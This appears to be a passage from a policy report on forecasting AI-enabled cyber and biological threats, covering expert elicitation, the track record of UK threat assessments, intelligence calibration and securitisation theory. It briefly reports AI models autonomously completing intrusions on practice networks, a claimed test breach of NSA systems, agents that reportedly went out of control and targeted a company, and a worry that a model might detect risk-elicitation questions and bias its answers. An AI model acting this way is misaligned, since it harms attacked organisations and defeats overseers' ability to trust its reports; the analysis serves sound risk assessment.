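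The experts and forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A government that relies on the same panel for both kinds of forecast has no reason to expect the errors to be the same size and cancel out. The mixed results suggest asking both specialists and trained forecasters, rather than assuming that either group is better at everything.

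After 65 of the 77 respondents saw the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions are useful because a new trial could prove them wrong within months.

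Superforecasters and specialists seem to agree more when they have a historical record to consult. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the 2022 tournament's estimates of catastrophes from disease. For natural diseases, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%. The gap was wider for the other biological risks, where the superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts. Both groups can consult a long record of natural epidemics, but there is no such record for engineered ones.

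### Who answers, and what they have seen

People who agree to spend weeks estimating AI risks may be more worried about them than colleagues who decline. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could trace, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants put themselves forward. The researchers acknowledge this possible bias, and also that experts asked only about their own field may be especially worried about it. Paying a random sample of specialists to take part would help, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a specialist.

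Experts also tend to stay close to any number they have recently seen, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. If a random number can shift people's answers, a serious-looking estimate from a research team probably can too.

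SaferAI's reviewers saw finished estimates of the risk without AI, and its researchers concede that this may have influenced the reviewers. According to their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested for this once by secretly replacing three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, before sending them to a reviewer. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and he had experience with the ordinary cyberattacks the figures described. An expert judging an attack that has never happened has much less experience to help identify a wrong number.

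### What an average hides

A panel's median can hide wide disagreement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Even the middle half of the estimates spanned a 200-fold range, but a minister who read only the summary would see the median of 0.3%.

The way organisers combine the answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose five experts put the chance of a grid attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, well below the 2% threshold for the grid equipment, but the average is 2.3%, which is above it. Almost all of that average comes from one expert, who may be the only one to have understood the threat or may be wrong. A government needs to see the five answers and the reasons for them, not just the average, to try to find out which.

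Delphi and IDEA are meant to expose these reasons. They do remove some false disagreements, such as those caused by two experts using different definitions of an attack, but they can also remove real ones. In the outbreak survey, the forecasters' estimates moved much closer together after they had seen the trial's results and each other's predictions. Parry and colleagues can't say how much of this came from the new evidence and how much from the wish to agree.

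### Too few people who know both subjects

To estimate how AI will change an attack on a water company, an expert needs to understand both AI and water companies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists, who considered people who understand both essential and very rare. Several of SaferAI's modellers co-wrote the paper, so its criticisms come partly from people who want the method to succeed.

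The workshop considered replacing experts with trained forecasters or with AI simulations of experts. Trained forecasters are easier to find, but participants doubted that they could judge highly technical questions, such as how much a model's skill would help with one step of an attack. Simulated experts are cheap and can repeat the exercise without fatigue whenever a new AI system comes out, whereas SaferAI's method can take up to a month of part-time work from each human expert for a single model. But simulation relies on AI to estimate how dangerous AI is, and Jackson and colleagues worry that a more capable model might recognise what the questions are for and give biased answers. Ministers may also be less willing to trust a number if no human expert will defend it.

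More detailed models don't solve the problem, because every added step needs another estimate from the same few people. The steps are also likely to be correlated, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it. A model with five steps has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten steps has 45. Most modellers assume the steps are independent, because they couldn't realistically estimate every correlation. Workshop participants warned that extra detail can therefore give a false sense of accuracy.

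### Whether the numbers are worth having

One objection to these numbers concerns how people use them after publication. Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. But in their discussion, they say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and conclude that governments need to do much more. A reader could easily mistake the 10% for a measurement. Anterola and colleagues used SaferAI's approach to propose safety thresholds, but had to choose illustrative success rates and numbers of attacks themselves, so their precise equations still rely on guesses.

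There is also no good way to check the results. Insurers can compare a model of flood losses with losses from actual floods, but nobody can do this for catastrophes that haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of the models. They suggest partial checks, such as changing an uncertain estimate to see whether the conclusion changes, though a model can pass such a test and still be wrong.

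Supporters reply that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. An official who calls an attack "unlikely" is also guessing, and a colleague can't tell which part of the guess to dispute. If two experts disagree tenfold about expected losses, a model like SaferAI's can show whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success, and someone can then look for evidence on that point. Numbers are also easier to prove wrong than vague words. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses hardly change, its makers have to explain why.

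Even if the absolute numbers are wrong, comparisons between them may hold, as with the Australian ranking. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models might produce very different estimates of annual losses but the same ranking of two defences by how much damage each would prevent. A department that can fund only one defence may need only that ranking.

When a government needs an absolute probability, the spread of the experts' answers matters more than the middle. Suppose that a major outbreak would do £200 billion of damage and that a safeguard would prevent half of it. The safeguard is worth up to £5 million a year if the annual chance of an outbreak is 0.005%, and up to £1 billion a year if the chance is 1%. Three-quarters of the forecasters in the outbreak survey gave estimates high enough to justify a safeguard costing £5 million, and about three-quarters gave estimates too low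 to justify one costing more than £1 billion. Whether to fund anything in between, such as a £100 million screening programme, depends on which forecasters the government believes.

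## How past threat assessments turned out

A government deciding which forecasters to believe can check how their earlier forecasts turned out. Official threat assessments suit this kind of check because agencies date them and often use standard terms for probability. If analysts have usually exaggerated threats, or usually played them down, officials can adjust the next probability estimate to correct for it.

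### Three British assessments of AI and hacking

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has assessed AI's effect on cyberattacks three times. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028, was published in autumn 2026.

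The agency's main worry changed over that time. In 2024 it expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, for instance by writing phishing emails without the usual mistakes. It thought less skilled attackers would get a "significant uplift" in such deception but none in moving through a network once inside. By May 2025 it thought it highly likely that the most important development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. That prediction has held up well so far. The Record, a news site, reports that the minister Dan Jarvis cited tests in which Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws, some of which people and automated tools had missed for more than two decades.

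The table compares six of the agency's judgements with events up to early December 2026.

| Judgement | Date | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | January 2024 | Serious British incidents rose sharply and then fell, and AI's share is unknown | Still open |
| Attackers will mostly improve existing methods | January 2024, May 2025 | Four familiar methods began 88% of incidents at large organisations | Borne out so far |
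| In the near term, only highly capable states will get the full benefit of AI in advanced attacks | May 2025 | Anyone can download a model that writes working exploits | Overtaken |
| Technical surprise is likely | May 2025 | AI's hacking skills improved faster than official estimates | Borne out |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | May 2025 | AI has completed attacks on practice networks, but there is no confirmed public case of a real one | Still open |
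| Attackers will highly likely use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Autumn 2026 | The deadline has not arrived | Still open |

The forecast that attacks would grow is hard to evaluate, even though the two years it covered are over. The NCSC counted fewer reports but many more serious incidents for 2025, then fewer serious incidents for 2026, a year that only partly overlaps with the forecast. The agency had written in 2024 that rises in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. Taken literally, that would mean attackers harnessed AI in 2025 and became worse at using it in 2026, even though the models were far better by then. Attack numbers change for too many other reasons to be a good test. Traces of AI agents on attackers' own servers would be better evidence.

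The judgement about highly capable states assumed that advanced attacks would need investment, expertise and good training data. AI developers have since supplied much of this to everyone through their models. For example, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits for about $1,000 each. The reasoning is therefore out of date, but it would be too strong to call the judgement wrong, because no public case shows a small criminal group using AI to match a leading state's most advanced operations.

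The warning of technical surprise was right. Within a year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) sharply raised its estimate of AI's progress in hacking, and new models then beat the revised trend. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely out of date. That presumably includes the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025, then less than 19 months old.

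But this warning could hardly have turned out wrong, because the NCSC never said what would count as a surprise. It was more useful as advice not to rely on the rest of the assessment for the full two years. Similarly, in the 2024 assessment, the NCSC assumed there would be no significant breakthrough towards "transformative" AI and asked readers to keep that assumption under review, but didn't specify what result would count as a breakthrough.

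### Whether attacks still need people

The most important open judgement is about automation. In May 2025 the NCSC judged the development of fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and thought skilled people would need to stay involved. "Development" could mean building the ability or using it on a victim. "To 2027" could mean the start of that year, less than four weeks away, or the end of it.

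For judging ability, the most relevant evidence is a practice network called Zero Energy, which AISI designed with the NCSC. It imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive research and follows many good security practices. Unlike in its earlier practice networks, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to KBY Technologies, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and models completed the attack the first time it was used.

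These attacks faced no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes harder challenges on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaws, and the model solved none in the "Elite" category.

If the NCSC's judgement is about real attacks, the closest public case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which people still intervened at perhaps four to six points. AI can now run a complete attack in a laboratory, but nobody has publicly confirmed a fully automated advanced attack on a real victim. The judgement may yet prove right, but it would be easier to check if the NCSC had said whether it meant laboratory attacks or real ones.

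In autumn 2026 the NCSC still expected AI to help attackers more than replace them. Constantin reports that it thought AI would almost certainly act as a "force multiplier". In its own summary, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judged AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. According to ABC News, it expected them to use AI more to scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities. KBY Technologies reports that four weeks later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the agency's security standards.

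Phrases like that will be hard to score later because they are not on the official probability yardstick. Richard Horne, the agency's head, used another such phrase in a speech when he spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). It sounds like the yardstick's "realistic possibility", which means 40–50%, but Horne may have meant something else.

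The forecast about ransomware on critical infrastructure does use a yardstick term, "highly likely", which means 80–90% and leaves a 10–20% chance that no such attack happens by 2028. But the headline of the NCSC's announcement, *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), left the probability out. If no attack happens, people who read only the headline will remember a false alarm. If ransomware does hit a power company, analysts may argue over whether "AI-powered malware" means code that AI wrote or code that uses AI while it runs. The NCSC could define the term now, before anyone knows which definition would favor its forecast.

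### The 2023 forecast for generative AI

The UK government published its annex on generative AI in 2023, so its forecasts to 2025 have all reached their date. Three of them are easy to check, and all three came true:

- **Hacking:** generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. No public case contradicts this.
- **Open-source models:** these were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial models by 2025. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks for most of that year.
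- **Speed of progress:** development was unlikely to slow down. It didn't.

The forecast about terrorism is harder to judge. The government thought the need for physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to using generative AI in sophisticated physical attacks. No major AI-enabled terrorist attack had been recorded by October 2026, which fits the forecast. But attackers may have lacked interest or skill rather than supplies, so we don't yet know whether the government's reasoning was correct.

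The government's assessment also expected risks to politics and society to become as significant as digital risks such as hacking. The 2024 elections gave little support to this prediction, since researchers found few viral fakes and no evidence that they changed any result. However, nobody can fairly judge the prediction right or wrong, because the government never explained how to compare a fake video with a ransomware attack on a hospital, and trust could erode without showing up in election results.

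Other statements were almost impossible to prove wrong. The government wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, which is compatible with any proportion. It also thought criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with generative AI, but didn't say less likely than what.

Most of the clearest forecasts said that something dramatic would not happen, while most of the alarming ones were vague. This makes the record look better than it is, because most dramatic events don't happen in any given two years. An analyst who always predicts that they won't will usually be right, but will miss every one that does happen.

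### How accurate intelligence forecasts are in general

A dozen judgements are far too few to measure calibration, but Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. Barnes ran the unit, which covered the Middle East and Africa, according to Mandel in the magazine Policy Options. Its analysts recorded a number for each probability word they used, such as 10% for "very unlikely". The numbers didn't appear in the finished reports, but they made it possible to score the forecasts.

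The analysts were very accurate, with forecasts on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who gave every event the same average probability. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

The analysts' main fault was too little confidence in their forecasts. Events they considered likely happened more often than they expected, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel attributes this caution to pressure on analysts to get important calls right.

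In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) again found that analysts were well calibrated but underconfident. They collected 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. The analysts were as good on key judgements as on the rest, so easy topics don't seem to explain the results.

Should a government therefore treat an official "unlikely" as even less likely than it sounds? Mandel and Barnes tested a formula that pushes every forecast away from 50%. If f is the original probability, the corrected one is:

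t = f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

This adjustment turns 75% into 92% and 25% into 8%. The forecasts' average distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, although the value of 2.2 was chosen to fit the same forecasts it corrected.

For a speculative threat, the correction could be a serious mistake. It lowers a 10% chance of an attack on the grid to 0.8%, which is below the 2% threshold for buying the backup equipment in the earlier example. The Canadian data don't support such a precise change at the low end, because the unit's scale had no value between 0% and 10%.

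The Canadian analysts were also mostly answering questions about ordinary politics, such as whether one country would attack another within six months, and they had decades of history to consult. A score of 0.24 for the average probability means that the events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time. Someone who is excellent at such questions may be much worse at estimating the chance of an attack that has never happened.

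Vague forecasts are another problem. In the first study, about 20% of the forecasts with numbers had outcomes too ambiguous to score, and about 16% of forecasts had no number because the analysts used words like "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes counted the ambiguous outcomes as partial or unknown, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. Treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still good, so leaving these forecasts out doesn't explain the Canadian result, but it would matter more for a document that uses "could" as often as the British annex does.

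Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they don't know how good the forecasts are or in which direction they tend to err.

### Two threats that analysts exaggerated

Averages don't explain how a large error happens. Historical cases are better for that, particularly where governments have since opened the files.

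In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed suspected missile sites, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

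The early US estimates of Soviet missile numbers, now declassified, relied heavily on what Soviet factories could build, because analysts knew little about what Soviet leaders had decided to build. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles itself, favoured especially high figures. An analyst who predicts AI attacks from capability tests alone could make the same mistake. Better evidence, including satellite photographs, corrected the error in 1961, but satellites can't show what hackers intend to do.

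In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that the evidence didn't support most of the agencies' main judgements. The agencies had based their claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was handling.

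The committee found that analysts had built new judgements on older ones without carrying over the uncertainty, an error it called "layering". Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a country kept some banned materials, 80% sure that if so it rebuilt its factories, and 80% sure that if so it made weapons. The chance that all three are true is 51%. If analysts treat each earlier conclusion as a fact, they will still report 80%. Lord Butler's British inquiry found a related problem, that the dossier the government published to make its case left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was.

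This could easily happen with AI. One team might conclude that a model can probably write an exploit, a second that criminals probably have the model, and a third that they will probably attack a hospital. A minister who reads only the third team's report would also need to see the other two probabilities.

### A missed attack and the wrong pandemic

Before September 2001, the US government had many warnings about al-Qaeda. The official commission on the attacks found that the CIA had tracked two future hijackers and learned in 2000 that one had flown to Los Angeles, but neither man was put on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix proposed checking flight schools for extremists, but nobody connected his proposal with the CIA's information. Most of that summer's intelligence pointed to an attack overseas, and the agencies had not written a full national estimate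 on terrorism since 1995, only an update in 1997.

The commission argued that more imagination might have helped, but so might a single official with access to all the files. Evidence of AI threats is scattered even more widely. A developer may know that someone is misusing its model, a security company may know the method, and an intelligence agency may know who the attacker is.

British planners took the threat of a pandemic seriously but prepared for the wrong kind. The 2017 risk register listed up to 750,000 possible deaths in Britain from pandemic influenza, but only up to 100 from other new infectious diseases. Covid-19, which was in the second category, killed more than 200,000 people there.

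The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had prepared for influenza, which they assumed would spread whatever they did, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and gave too little thought to slowing the virus through testing, tracing and isolation. Part of the influenza plan was still useful. The grade in the risk register was about right for a pandemic as a whole, but it hid how narrow the planning was.

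Agencies that fear repeating one kind of error can also become more prone to the other. Mandel and Barnes describe how agencies shift their tolerance for false alarms and missed warnings in response to criticism, a pattern they call "accountability ping-pong". The Iraq estimate came only a year after agencies had failed to stop the September 2001 attacks. That failure may have made analysts less willing to give reassurance, though it is hard to prove that it affected the estimate. Scoring many forecasts gives an agency a steadier basis for judgment than reacting to its latest scandal.

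### Why hindsight misleads

Famous failures are a poor sample of an agency's work. In the first Canadian study, about 6% of the forecasts, or roughly 90, rated the wrong outcome as more likely. Examining only those 90 would make the unit look hopeless, even though about 1,400 others were right. The four historical cases can show how errors happen, but not how often. Secret successes also distort the picture, because the public can't check an agency's claim that it has stopped an attack.

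People who know what happened also tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results of the trips were. Afterwards, participants generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The clues to the September 2001 attacks look obvious now partly because people have forgotten the many other clues that led nowhere. A written forecast with a number is therefore much better evidence of what an official expected than the official's memory of having been worried.

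Events that a perfect forecaster rates as unlikely will still sometimes happen. The NCSC's "unlikely" for fully automated attacks means 25–35%, so such an attack in 2027 would not show that the estimate was bad. Suppose the NCSC says 30%, a critic says 70%, and a minister trusts them equally. If the attack happens, the minister should raise the probability that the critic's estimate was better from 50% to 70%. The minister would then have reason to listen to the critic more, but not to ignore the NCSC.

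If an agency makes many forecasts and the events it calls "unlikely" never happen, it is probably overstating their likelihood, however good its record looks. For example, if it gives ten unrelated events a 30% chance each, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is under 3%.

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If power and water companies heed Horne's demand for better security, there may be no AI-powered ransomware attack on them by 2028, and the NCSC's 80–90% forecast will look like a false alarm. The agency handled this better in one part of its 2025 assessment, which gave a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or stayed the same. If defences improve instead, that forecast no longer applies and shouldn't be counted as a mistake. If the NCSC gave two probabilities, one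 with better defences and one without, a later reviewer could score whichever applied, and ministers could see how much the agency expects the defences to help.

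## Securitisation: when calling AI a security threat changes the response

A government can estimate a threat accurately and still overreact, because its response also depends on what kind of problem officials think they have. If they see AI-written malware as the fault of careless software companies, they will probably demand updates and impose fines. If they see it as an assault on the nation, they may turn to secret orders and emergency powers. Political scientists call the second approach securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify measures outside normal politics. Research on securitisation mainly helps in estimating C in the rule for action, because exceptional measures often have drawbacks that nobody includes in the estimate.

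### How the theory works

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of security studies, set out securitisation theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In a "securitising move", a speaker with some authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as the state, and that normal procedures are too slow to save it. If the audience accepts this claim, the speaker can break rules that would otherwise apply. The move fails if the audience rejects the claim, even if the danger is real.

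Suppose a minister tells parliament that hackers with AI could black out the country within weeks, and asks for the power to read everyone's chatbot conversations without a warrant. That is a securitising move, and parliament is the audience. If the minister instead responds to the same threat by asking for £50 million in the annual budget for backup grid equipment, that is ordinary politics.

Each part of the minister's speech affects the rule for action. Calling the threat existential makes L so large that almost any probability justifies the measure. Calling it urgent rules out waiting for better evidence. And breaking the usual rules often removes people, such as judges, auditors and opposition politicians, who would have checked the estimates of e and C.

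Buzan and his colleagues thought it was usually better to return an issue to ordinary politics, which they called desecuritisation, though they accepted that some aggressors leave a state no choice but to treat them as a security threat.

Later scholars found gaps in the theory. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that it explains too little about the audience, which might be the public, a parliament or a few colleagues in a closed meeting. Didier Bigo studied how police and border officials turned migration into a security matter through daily routines, such as checking databases, without a dramatic speech. Both criticisms are relevant to AI because companies and officials make so many decisions about it in private.

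### Threats, risks and ordinary problems

Officials can take a danger seriously without treating it as an emergency. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes between presenting AI as a threat, as a risk and as an ordinary political problem. The last row of the table adds an example.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | A direct danger to the survival of something valuable | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
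| Aim | Defend against the danger | Improve management and resilience | Get the most benefit from trade-offs |
| What it justifies | Secrecy and other exceptional measures | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise with other goals |
| Possible response to AI that finds software flaws | A secret order to shut it down | Tests before release and faster updates | Liability rules that balance safety against cost |

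They applied this scheme to 25 American texts by government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the media. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat" and "regulation", and counted how often the codes occurred together.

"Risk" appeared 1,135 times and coincided with "regulation" 66 times, about six times per 100 uses. "Threat" appeared 383 times and coincided with "regulation" only seven times, about two per 100. "Security" coincided more often with "threat", at about 23 per 100 uses, than with "risk", at about 13. People who wrote about threats were less likely to mention regulation in the same passage, as the theory would predict. But seven is a small number, and the difference may come from the subject, since someone writing about foreign spies has less reason to discuss regulation than someone writing about faulty products.

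Government texts used both kinds of language. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly discussed risk and regulation, while a 2024 State Department statement presented AI as neither a threat nor a risk. Technical organisations more often described AI as a danger to all of humanity, which Buzan and Wæver call macrosecuritisation. This framing can conflict with national security concerns, because a danger to humanity is a reason for the United States and China to cooperate, while a national threat assessment may name China as the danger.

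Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing AI as a risk allows more sustainable and cooperative policy. That may be true, but word counts can't establish it, because they measure how people wrote and not how the policies turned out. The researchers also chose government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their results can't show how often American officials talk about AI in these terms.

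Members of Congress took the risk approach in a May 2026 letter to the National Cyber Director (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They warned that AI could find and exploit software flaws on a scale that existing procedures could not handle. They asked him to bring government and industry together to plan for a surge in reports of these flaws, and to give trusted defenders more access to the AI. The members clearly thought the danger was serious, but they asked for nothing outside normal politics.

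### When imagined attacks justify new powers

Securitisation can also happen in cautious technical documents. In 2021 the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute published two reports on AI. One discussed how terrorists might use it, and the other how police in South and South-East Asia could use it against terrorists online. Critical scholars of terrorism have analysed the language of both. They labelled passages without preset categories, so that the themes would come from the text, and then grouped the labels into broader narratives.

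On this reading, the reports present AI as already part of everyday life and certain to spread, but give little detail about how people use it. Terrorism with AI then seems like the natural next step, and the imagined attacks become a reason for the police to adopt AI. Because the advice comes from technical experts at the UN, readers may not notice that it involves political choices, such as which threats to prevent and what powers the police should have.

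The weakest step in that chain is the one from terrorists to police. Even if terrorists will use AI, it doesn't follow that AI will help catch them. Suppose ten of a million people on a website are terrorists, and a program flags 99% of terrorists and 1% of everyone else. The police will get about 10,000 names, only about ten of them terrorists. The program's e could be low and its C very high, even if the threat is real.

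The analysis covers only two reports, both older than ChatGPT, and another reader might group the same passages differently. It doesn't show that any government bought AI or expanded police powers because of the reports. The UN's experts were less alarmist than a summary of their narratives might suggest. They wrote that whether AI is the future of terrorism "remains to be seen".

### Two warnings about exaggeration

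Tom Johansmeyer argues for calm in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary that the British defence think tank RUSI published but doesn't endorse. He compares fear of AI with the earlier fear of cyber war. In 1993 two analysts at RAND announced that cyber war was coming. Nearly twenty years later the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that it had never happened and probably never would, but the fear kept growing. Johansmeyer thinks exaggerating AI's effect on hacking will take money and attention from present dangers, such as Russia and natural disasters. It could also escalate a conflict, especially if governments try to deter AI attacks by threatening retaliation.

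Johansmeyer's comparison is better evidence about how fear spreads than about AI. Rid defined war narrowly, as requiring violence, so he could be right even though a cyberattack has since stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover. Johansmeyer also thought AI was unlikely to change the balance much. That now looks doubtful on capability, since AI has completed whole attacks on practice networks, but the fall in serious British incidents in 2026 fits his view better.

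He also treats frequent use of "could" and "may" as a sign of weak analysis, but analysts can't avoid conditional words when writing about an attack that has never happened.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, argue that talk of speculative dangers can make armed forces less careful with their own AI. Engineers of nuclear and defence systems have long had to show that the risk of failure stays below an accepted threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have instead promoted standards shaped by a supposed arms race and by fears of human extinction. A general who sees losing the race as the greatest danger may accept a model that would fail the tests for other military equipment.

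Suppose the accepted standard for a system that identifies targets is one error in 10,000 uses, but commanders accept one in 100 because they think a rival is ahead. Over 10,000 uses, they should expect about 100 errors instead of one, and an estimate of the threat from the rival would not include those errors.

Only test and procurement records could show how far armed forces have actually lowered their standards. A rival's progress can be a good reason to accept more risk, and urgency may bring more money for testing. The argument is still useful because most critics of securitisation overlook this drawback: calling AI a security threat can tighten the rules for the public's AI while loosening them for the government's.

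### The case for calling something a security threat

Some threats are grave, and treating them as ordinary problems can be a worse mistake than securitising them. Ordinary politics is slow because it gives everyone with an interest a chance to object. That is usually a strength, but an attacker who can copy a new hacking tool within days could use it before a consultation ends. The political theorist Rita Floyd has argued that securitisation can be morally right if the threat is real, the response is proportionate, and exceptional measures are more likely to work than ordinary ones.

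Officials may also have good reasons for secrecy, as with the weaknesses that AI companies found in cryptography. Similarly, revealing what a spy in a criminal group reported could get the spy killed. In such cases the public can't see the best evidence, and a critic who calls the warning unsupported may not know what the government knows.

A security label can also bring money and speed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US health and defence departments ran Operation Warp Speed together. They ordered hundreds of millions of doses before trials had shown that the vaccines worked, and the first vaccine was in use by December 2020. Preparations for dangers that nobody treats as urgent can go unfunded for years, as the recommendations of Britain's pandemic exercise did.

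In August 2026 more than 100 technology and financial companies called for urgent action in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that attacks using AI would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and that hospitals and water plants were at risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reports that the letter followed several real breaches involving advanced models, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents went out of control and targeted the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the signatories sell AI for cyber defence, but these breaches support the warning better than imagined attacks would. Companies also don't need emergency powers to fix old weaknesses sooner.

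### What the study of language can't show

Discourse analysis can't determine whether a threat is real. True and false warnings may contain the same words, since both involve an enemy, a terrible loss and a call for quick action. When Winston Churchill warned Britain about German air power in the 1930s, he overstated the number of German aircraft but was right about the danger. An analyst who coded his speeches would have found plenty of securitising language but learned nothing about Hitler's plans.

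The texts alone also cannot show that the language caused a policy. Officials may decide on a measure first and find the alarming words afterwards, or a real attack may prompt both the words and the measure. To separate these explanations, researchers need minutes, drafts or interviews that show what officials believed before they acted. Governments often keep such records of security decisions secret for decades.

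For an assessor, then, the theory is a tool for examining the response, not for estimating p.

### Senator Warner's claim

A remark in the US Senate shows how an alarming claim can change as it spreads. On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* repeated the claim from The Economist.

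On social media, this was reported as the NSA confirming a breach. But there had been no outside attack, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The NSA had reportedly used Mythos itself to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote The Economist's article, said the quotation should not be taken literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats. No government agency has publicly confirmed the claim, as International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* points out.

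Warner's remark is good evidence that he was alarmed, and some evidence that Rudd was. It is weak evidence about p for a real attack, because the public doesn't know which systems the testers chose, what access they gave the model at the start, or how much people helped it. If the testers started the model inside the networks, as testers often do, an outside attacker would face a much harder task.

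Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of advanced models before release. That would take an ordinary law, so even a claim this dramatic doesn't have to lead to exceptional measures. The US government took an exceptional measure the next day, but no public evidence connects it with his remark.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary system for testing such models before release.

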